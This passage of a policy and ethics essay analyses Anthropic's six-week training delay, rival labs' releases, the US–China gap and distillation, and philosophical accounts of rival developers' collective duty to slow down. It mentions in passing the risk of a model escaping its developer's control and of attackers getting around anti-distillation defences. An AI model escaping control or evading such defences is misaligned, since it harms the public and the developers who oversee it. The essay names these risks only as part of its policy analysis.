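Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

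The delay looks smaller beside Anthropic's own acceleration. A few weeks earlier, the evaluators at METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. A company working at double speed makes 24 months of progress in a year, measured at its old pace. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would lose about three of the 12 extra months. Delaying only pretraining would slow it less, because it could go on improving models it had already pretrained. The 14-day wait is shorter still, and would lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent if each generation of models took six months.

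The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* had described a hypothetical pause that cost the company perhaps $2 billion in value per day. That pause was open-ended and followed a failure of the safety evidence, so it would have been much more alarming than a planned six-week delay. The shares may also have risen for other reasons. But the episode weakens the claim that a frontier developer cannot hold back even briefly.

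It is harder to say how much safer the next Claude model will be. Moving 100 people to safety work suggests that Anthropic did not simply wait, but a delay reduces the danger only if the work succeeds. Independent evaluators inside the company could compare the model's behaviour and security in January with what they would have been in November. Without such a comparison, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the delay made its own systems less dangerous.

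### What rivals did meanwhile

Google did not slow down, although Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had expressed support for Amodei's pacing plan in September. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's latest model on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on an index of benchmark results, counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (Google, 2026) lists two other new models in the same series, Carbon and Hydrogen.

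These releases are weaker evidence of rivals exploiting a pause than they may seem. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that Google was already close to releasing Gemini 4 in September, after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had done most of the work before OpenAI's September pause. Neon came out 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, so it cannot have been a response to that. Neon also scored only one point higher than Carbon, so the four releases in seven weeks were not all large advances. Google would probably have released much the same models whatever OpenAI did.

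That is still evidence against the hope that one company's restraint would quickly slow the others. But Google, which had kept going, did not overtake OpenAI either. About two months after OpenAI paused, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Neon third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A company can evidently pause briefly without losing the lead, although the full disadvantage may appear only later, since models released in November depend partly on training from before the pause.

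According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, OpenAI issued its public statement on 30 November only hours after Amodei's essay. Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and said the limits could rise as safety measures improved. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's example prompted the statement, because a few hours is very little time for a company to write a statement of policy, and both companies were under the same public pressure. OpenAI's decision in September to match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators is better evidence, because Altman made it in reply to Amodei's essay and committed OpenAI to something specific.

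### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that when he talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America must slow down before somebody builds a system that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Amodei makes a milder version of this argument in his September essay, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

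A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk questions the assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed if American ones held back. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The author compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. One way they benefit is through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, pick up published techniques, or benefit from stolen secrets.

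The estimate combines three figures:

- Epoch AI, the research group, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, going by the dates of public release.
- The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead.
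- The institute also estimated that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese developers.

Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch measured. This match supports the difference between the two estimates, but not either estimate on its own. If greater computing power gave a ten-month lead and distillation reduced it by three, the result would fit Epoch's figure just as well, and Chinese developers would depend on distillation less than half as much. The author acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and the institute had to rely on results such as distillation experiments by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

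The 13-month estimate also depends on the assumption that computing power mainly determines the gap. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months, so an eightfold advantage would give an expected lead of about 9.75 months. An advantage in methods could also change the result. To the objection that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips by using them more efficiently, the author replies that developers with more chips can run more experiments, and that good ideas from China also spread to American companies.

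The author thinks the headline figures may be too low. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates understates the American lead by perhaps another two months. Drafting also includes more than distillation. With these adjustments, the gap would be about nine months now and more than 15 without drafting.

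If Chinese developers rely this much on learning from American models, an American slowdown would partly slow them too. Suppose that American developers start seven months ahead but make only six months' normal progress in a year. If Chinese developers make a full year's progress, the gap shrinks to one month. If they lose three months' progress because they have fewer new models to learn from, it shrinks to four months. The lead shrinks but does not disappear in either case, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on computing power or on automated research would cost America part of its lead but probably not all of it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap after a slowdown is the figure that matters for pacing, and that today's gap does not show how large it would be.

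Delaying releases is a different policy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers could then lose about six months of new models to learn from, which could leave the balance much as it was. But the American companies would keep building more capable models in private. A release delay might therefore slow rivals without making the developer's internal systems any less dangerous, although it would leave more time to test them before public release.

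Chinese developers may soon be able to learn less from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's estimate that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, America's lead should grow, and its government could slow American companies with less fear of losing that lead. But an American slowdown would then do less to slow China, because Chinese developers would rely more on their own work.

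Recent changes in the gap are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, but attributes this to tighter chip controls as well as defences against distillation. According to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Chinese companies' remote use of chips provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips provide another fifth. Tencent's president has said the new controls will slow the training of its models. If Chinese progress slows this winter, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic will be only one possible cause, and probably not the main one.

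ChinaTalk's analysis is also about a whole country slowing down. Restraint by a single American company would slow Chinese developers much less. If only Anthropic held back, they could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models, and would lose only what they could have learned from Anthropic's next model and not from the others. Drafting therefore gives the American government a better reason to act alone than it gives any American company.

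Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Americans comfortable with slowing down. She found that people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead first could not say how far would be enough. They pointed to China's engineers and electricity, but most leading Chinese-born researchers who work in America have stayed, and spare electricity is of little use without advanced chips. An American slowdown may not set much of an example in China either. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see both positions in the American debate as ways to contain China. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that reading easier to believe.

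### The "race to the top"

Amodei says he founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful developer at the frontier could lower the risk from the whole industry. Under this theory, other companies would adopt its published safety methods and have to match its practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

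Anthropic has some evidence that its restraint influenced others. Within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built biological weapons filters like Anthropic's. Anthropic also says the principles behind such frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this is the company's own account. By May 2024, governments were asking every leading developer for a safety framework, so some of the frameworks would probably exist without Anthropic's example.

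Companies also gave up fairly little to adopt the practices that spread. Anthropic says that it implemented its current safeguards at reasonable cost, and that stronger ones may need collective action. The fact that rivals copied a framework is therefore weak evidence that they would copy a long delay. Companies can also copy a weaker policy. When Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, it gave every other developer a respectable argument for refusing to make that promise.

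thezvi, the pen name of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, likes the way Amodei uses recruitment, though he worries a little that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the companies they rejected. His main criticism is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. He thinks that even the best safety practices in the industry are woefully inadequate, so getting everyone to adopt them is poor compensation for getting there faster. He adds that Anthropic could also set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees. He accepts that leading the field speeds it up and that the strategy still works from behind, only less powerfully.

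The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic's example reduces risk by more than its participation in the race adds. Suppose that researchers will learn to make AI reliably safe in two years, and that until then each new generation of models carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Two generations in that time carry a total risk of 19 per cent. If Anthropic's example cuts the risk to 9 per cent per generation, but competition from Anthropic leads to a third generation in the same two years, the total rises to about 25 per cent. The example would have to cut the risk per generation below about 6.8 per cent to make up for the third generation.

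Nobody knows how much Anthropic has changed the pace or safety of AI development. Without it, OpenAI and Google might have raced just as fast, in which case any improvement in safety is a gain. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace makes that harder to assume, since a company moving this fast at the frontier puts at least some pressure on its rivals. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about whether Anthropic needs to lead, because Amodei concedes that the benefits do not require it. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei has enough evidence to show whether Anthropic's existence has lowered the risk overall. A delay avoids much of the dispute, because a developer that slows down can set an example without speeding up the field.

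### Where the risk is additive

One developer's restraint can lower some of the risks from frontier AI but not others. It helps most with disasters that start inside the developer itself, such as its own model escaping its control. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2.1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, or about 10 per cent in total. If one of them eliminated its own risk and the others did not respond, the total would fall to about 8 per cent. This risk is additive, because each developer's precautions help whatever the others do. The reasons Anthropic gave for its six-week delay, better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, mostly concern risks of this kind.

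Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least protected model that is capable enough, so strong filters at one company achieve little once a rival offers an equally capable model without them. The filters may still achieve a great deal before that happens. If the only unprotected rivals are six or seven months behind, the leader's filters protect the public for roughly that long, and the leader can extend that time by making its model harder to copy.

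The effect on the race remains the most uncertain. OpenAI's position in November and Chinese developers' dependence on American models suggest that a leader can slow down a little without making matters worse. Google's releases suggest that the leader's rivals will not slow down in response, at least at first. This evidence supports short delays by a single developer more than a long pause. It does not support the claim that one competitor's restraint makes no difference. Anthropic's argument that restraint could backfire applies best to a long pause by a careful developer with a careless rival close behind, and by the company's own account this situation had not arisen by February.

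Better data could settle much of this. Embedded evaluators could record when each developer starts training a model and how long it spends on safety tests, then check whether a pause by one developer changes what its rivals do. If rivals shorten their tests to take advantage of the pause, restraint is backfiring. A list of when each company adopted or dropped particular safety practices would help test the idea of a race to the top, especially if it separated practices that demand little of a company from those that demand a lot.

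The most useful comparison for Chinese developers would be between their progress in different skills. ChinaTalk argues that they have learned most from American models in coding, where customers can see a model's actions even when the company hides its reasoning. If American developers held back new models and Chinese progress slowed mainly in coding, the likely cause would be the lack of new models to learn from, since a shortage of chips should slow progress in every skill.

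## Whether rivals can owe something together before they are organised

If a risk falls only when several developers hold back together, the duty to reduce it would have to belong to them as a group. The third premise of the case against any duty is that they cannot hold a duty as a group, because the group is not an agent. Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on cases where strangers happen to be nearby when somebody needs help.

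### Strangers on a train

The debate began with Virginia Held's article "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970). Her main example, quoted in Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015), involves seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest attacks the smallest and strangles them to death within five minutes, while the other five do nothing. None of the five could have stopped the attack alone, but two or more acting together very probably could have, without serious injury. Held concludes that the five are together to blame.

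She thought this was true only when any reasonable person could see what to do. If strangers cannot tell which action is right, she argued, nobody can blame them for failing to take a particular one, but they may still be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose. The second claim fits the AI race better, because developers disagree about how much to slow down and how to check that everybody has, but they could set up a way to settle such disagreements.

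The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks strangers can be jointly to blame if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. In his view, this knowledge matters more to acting as a group than organisation does. His test would make it easier to blame developers for failing to warn one another about a dangerous flaw than for failing to slow down by a particular amount.

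Frontier developers are in some ways better placed to organise than Held's passengers were. There are only a few of them, they know each other, and they have had years to talk instead of five minutes. But developers are rivals and may gain by not acting, whereas the passengers gained nothing by staying in their seats.

### Who has the duty

Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only groups with enough structure to be moral agents can have duties to act. She also doubts that an individual can have a duty to do something only a group could do. This seems to leave nobody with a duty when the necessary group does not exist. Collins argues that individuals in this situation can have duties to organise into a group, which acquires the duty to act once it exists.

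Collins's later book *Group Duties* (2019) divides groups into three kinds, as Gendreau's (2020) review explains. A "collective", such as a company, has shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. The members of a "coalition" knowingly share a goal but have no such procedure. Any other set of agents is a "combination". Only a collective can have duties of its own, but Collins expects more from the members of a coalition than from those of a combination. Each member of a combination should do what is best given what the others will probably do, whereas each member of a coalition should do its part on the presumption that the others will do theirs.

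Rival developers look like a combination, because each plans around what it expects the others to do. If it became common knowledge that they all wanted to slow down, they would become a coalition, and a developer could no longer justify racing simply by predicting that its rivals would race.

Lawford-Smith is more sceptical. She thinks it is useless to tell an unorganised group to act, because such a group cannot take advice. In one of her examples, three friends come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has only a conditional duty to push if the others push or show that they are willing to.

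Lawford-Smith allows two exceptions, in which a claim about a group is a harmless way of talking about each member. The first is when every contribution helps, as with donations for mosquito nets. If AI risk is additive, "developers ought to hold back" can mean that each of them ought to. The second is when success requires everyone to contribute. She imagines a supermarket that will stop using plastic bags only if no customer complains, so each customer ought to keep quiet. This resembles weakest-link risk, but only while nobody has refused, because after the first complaint the other customers' silence achieves nothing.

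She accepts that her position rules out calling a death "avoidable" when a crowd lets somebody die and no agent could have prevented it. She would say only that each person failed to take steps towards forming a group. That is hard to believe about the subway car, where the victim would probably have lived if two passengers had stood up.

Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, argues that non-agents can have obligations. As Lawford-Smith explains, Wringe thinks those who have an obligation can differ from those responsible for carrying it out. An obligation could then fall on everybody in the world, even though only individuals and institutions can act on it. His main concern is basic rights, such as the right to enough food. People keep these rights when their government collapses, so somebody must still have the matching obligation, and in the last resort that is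 humanity as a whole. Each person must then help to coordinate a response.

Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, offers another reason to reject Lawford-Smith's conclusion. Wringe argues that people who could have helped prevent a harm may rightly feel collective regret about it even if no agent capable of preventing it existed, as long as they could have formed one. After a disaster, the staff of rival developers might feel something closer to collective regret than to the thought that each of them had merely failed to send a signal.

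Anne Schwenkenbecher starts from how people reason when they face a problem together. Someone may ask "What should I do, given what the others will do?" or "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, argues that people can have an obligation together without a committee. They have one when they can solve a morally important problem together but not separately, when careful moral thinking would lead all of them, or enough of them, to see the same joint option as the best one, and when they can work out what each should contribute. But Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, expected unorganised groups to acquire such duties only rarely.

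These accounts differ more about why a developer has a duty than about what the duty requires. Wringe derives the duty to organise from an obligation the group already has, whereas Collins and Lawford-Smith derive it from the good that an organised group could do. So even if the third premise is true, someone may still have a duty to act. A developer that helps to form a group makes joint restraint more likely, which reduces the expected risk.

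Lawford-Smith considers the objection that organising raises the same difficulty again, because signalling is pointless if nobody else does it. She replies that one person can signal alone but cannot complete the joint action alone, and that signalling is usually much less burdensome. A similar reply works for the regress among states, which has the same form. She concedes that a group may still fail to form after everybody has signalled, for example because nobody will take the lead or they cannot agree on a plan.

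### Two factories on one river

An unwilling competitor raises a different problem. *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert, 2015) describes two factory owners, Ann and Ben, who each employ 100 people beside the same river. Both factories release waste that kills the fish and ruins a downstream community of 100 people. Either factory's waste would do this damage on its own, and the other's adds nothing to it. An owner who switched to clean production while the other did not would go out of business.

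If both factories pollute, 200 people keep their livelihoods. If only one pollutes, 100 do, because the clean factory closes and the fish still die. If both produce cleanly, all 300 do. But each owner would pollute even if the other did not, and each knows this about the other. Neither owner can improve the outcome alone, so on the view that people should do whatever has the best results, both act rightly when they pollute. Yet together they destroy 100 people's livelihoods, which would have survived if both had produced cleanly.

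Pinkert thinks something must be wrong with at least one of the two owners. He rejects a rule telling each owner to do what would be best if both did it, because an owner who followed it alone would put 100 employees out of work and save nobody. He also hesitates to blame the pair as a group, because it would be unfair to blame Ann for the result if she would gladly have gone clean with Ben but he refused.

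Pinkert's solution is to judge people partly by what they would have done. They should act for the best as things are, and also be disposed to act for the best if others behaved differently. Ann and Ben meet the first requirement but violate the second, because each would have kept polluting even if the other had not polluted. This shows that they do not care enough about other people's livelihoods. Pinkert proves that when a group of any size needlessly fails, at least one member violates one of these requirements. The proof assumes that all members know the relevant facts, and would still know them if the others acted differently.

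The two labs are in the same position if the risk is weakest-link and they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if its rival held back. Pinkert would fault both labs for that disposition.

In the assurance game, each lab is willing to hold back if the other does, but both may still race because neither can see the other's choice in time. Pinkert admits that his requirement cannot apply in its original form when people choose simultaneously, so he adjusts it to what each has reason to expect. Two willing labs with good reason to distrust each other would then be blameless for racing. They lack information that they could get by talking, so the duty to organise helps here where Pinkert's principle does not.

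In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) also thinks that willingness matters. He takes up Robert Goodin's worry that members of a group can too easily excuse one another, each pointing out that the others will not act. For Aas, a member may hold back only if they are reasonably uncertain that the others will act and are ready to join in once they become confident that the others will.

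Aas gives the example of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguard. Only the guards, acting together, can remove him, but spies make it impossible for them to plan. A guard who strikes first and gets no help will suffer horribly, so no guard is obliged to strike first. Guards who are ready to join in have done all they must, but those who would falter have not, even though both behave the same way. Aas also argues that an unorganised group can itself have a duty if its members ought to be ready and their readiness would make joint action likely enough. He thinks the great powers that failed to stop Germany before the Second World War were probably such a group.

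Those powers were also rivals, so they are a better model for the AI race than passengers on a train. But developers have less excuse than the guards. Although antitrust law limits what developers may agree to, it does not stop a developer from publicly announcing what it would do if the others did the same.

### Launching the boat

A joint rescue makes the accounts easier to compare. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) imagine two people, Alessandro and Olivier, who can save two children only by working together. They note that it would make sense to tell the pair, "You must save the two children!"

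Suppose instead that four strangers on a beach see a swimmer drowning. Three people can launch the only boat, the sea is calm, and the rescuers would only get their clothes wet. If all four do nothing, nobody would say that they all behaved well. Held, Wringe and Schwenkenbecher would say that they failed together, while Collins and Lawford-Smith would say that each failed to call out to the others or walk to the boat.

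Now suppose the four are fish sellers with rival stalls on the beach. Each takes in £100 an hour, and customers who find a stall closed go to one that is open. If three sellers spend an hour on the rescue, each loses £100 and the fourth takes in £400. All four want the swimmer saved, but each would most like to be the one who stays ashore.

Losing £100 does not excuse anyone from saving a life. The money has more effect on how far the sellers can trust each other. A sunbather who shouts "I'll come if you do" has no reason to lie. But if a fish seller's false promise sends two rivals to the boat, he and the other remaining seller take £200 each, while the boat stays on the sand and the swimmer drowns. The other sellers know this, so they have less reason to believe him.

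The duty to organise still holds after this change, but it becomes more demanding. A seller now has to signal that she is willing and also make the signal believable, perhaps by handing her cash box to a bystander until the boat is in the water. For developers, the equivalent is a conditional commitment with inspections and a deposit. This weakens Lawford-Smith's point that duties to organise demand little, although setting up a deposit is still much less of a burden than leaving a stall unattended and hoping that two rivals will follow.

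Disagreement is a bigger problem for Schwenkenbecher's account than competition is. Sellers who think carefully about what they should do together will not count the chance to win a rival's customers as a reason to let somebody drown. But one of them might honestly believe that the boat would capsize and drown the rescuers as well. In her *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium on 'Getting Our Act Together'*, Schwenkenbecher accepts that such disagreement undermines a collective obligation if the people who disagree are reasonable, well informed and morally motivated.

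That is a serious limitation for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a sudden catastrophe is likely, and Amodei, who wants to slow down, rejects a full pause. On Schwenkenbecher's account, developers probably do not yet have a joint obligation to slow down by any particular amount. They may have a joint obligation to share warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models, which few reasonable people would oppose. A company cannot escape an obligation by disagreeing for convenience, since only honest and informed disagreement counts.

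Held's verdict on the subway car becomes harder to apply, because people now give up more by helping and may disagree about what to do, but her claim about failing to form a group is unaffected. Wringe's account is also unaffected, since the obligation he describes does not depend on whether the members are friendly. But that independence makes it less useful as advice, because a seller who hears that "the beach" has an obligation still doesn't know whether to leave her stall.

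Under Pinkert's principle, any seller is at fault if he would stay behind even if two others were at the boat and needed a third. But if three have already gone, the fourth does the swimmer no harm by staying. The principle allows him to keep the £400, though the other three would object.

### Taking up the slack

The three sellers who go lose £300 between them. A fair split among all four would be £75 each, so the one who stays should pay £25 to each of the others. He can easily afford it, since he has gained £300. If he refuses, each of the others bears £25 more than a fair share.

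Some philosophers think they are not required to. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the duty to help others is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more because others do less than they should. Others hold that justice requires only a fair share, but that people may still have a humanitarian duty to do more. The second view is better in an emergency. The three have a legitimate complaint against the fourth, but that does not justify letting the swimmer drown.

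Willing developers can make up for unwilling ones only with some kinds of risk. If the danger falls once three of five developers hold back, three willing ones can do everything necessary while the other two profit. If the risk is weakest-link, extra care by four developers can't make up for a reckless fifth. The four are then excused from holding back, but they must still try to persuade the fifth.

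Additive risk falls between these cases. Suppose that five developers ought to delay their next models by six weeks each, or 30 weeks in total, and that a week's delay does the same good whichever developer makes it. If two refuse, the other three would each have to wait ten weeks to reach the same total. The refusers would gain ten weeks on them, which is most of a three-month lead. If the refusers are the least careful, the extra waiting could increase the danger by putting one of them in front.

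A willing developer should therefore do its own share, and more if it can do so without letting a careless rival take the lead. Beyond that point, it should focus on changing what the unwilling developers do. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, suggests that people who share an obligation may sometimes use force to make the others comply. Companies may not force each other to comply, but they can ask a legislature to do so, and if the law covers the unwilling developers, the willing ones no longer have to make up for them.

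### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of rival developers tried to take a first step together. By 29 July, 1,171 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies. The signatories warn that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that industry, governments and society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

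They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. They do not yet ask anybody to slow down. Because this is a request for the means to act together, it is closer to Held's second claim and Collins's duty to organise than to a duty to hold back.

The list of names matters as much as the request. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If the chief scientists of five companies each privately think a slowdown may become necessary,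 but each expects the others to treat the suggestion as weakness, none of them will raise it. A public list solves this problem because each signatory can see the other names and knows that the others can see theirs. Five confidential letters would not, because no writer would know what the others had written.

In Collins's terms, the statement may have turned some of the signatories from a combination into a coalition, at least for the purpose of developing tools for pacing. It did less to make their employers a coalition, because the signatories' published comments are personal and a company does not adopt a goal just because its staff sign a statement. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, for example, but Zuckerberg did not back Amodei's plan when it appeared in September.

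In a comment under the statement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, the obstacle is developers' unwillingness, which the ability condition does not excuse. Aas would ask whether each developer would still be unwilling if the others agreed to stop. We cannot tell from the statement, because the signatories did not promise to do anything, even on condition that others did the same.

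Signing therefore fulfils only part of the duty to organise. Collins (2019) argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate with others when they could do more good together. Lawford-Smith notes that a signal can take as little effort as adding one's name to an online forum. But she means a conditional offer to cooperate, and the signatories said only that tools for cooperation should exist. A stronger statement would have committed each of them to support a pause at their own company if specified rivals accepted the same terms and inspectors.

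How much of the duty remains after signing depends on what the signatory can do next, as Young's model of shared responsibility would suggest. A junior engineer who signs and then argues for joint safety rules at work may have done most of what anyone could reasonably ask. A chief scientist can help design those rules, and a chief executive can offer them to rivals. Schulman wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Amodei went further than signing when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September. A signatory with similar power who has done nothing since July has not fulfilled the duty. A refusal from the US government would not end it, because a developer can make its rivals a conditional offer without the government's support.
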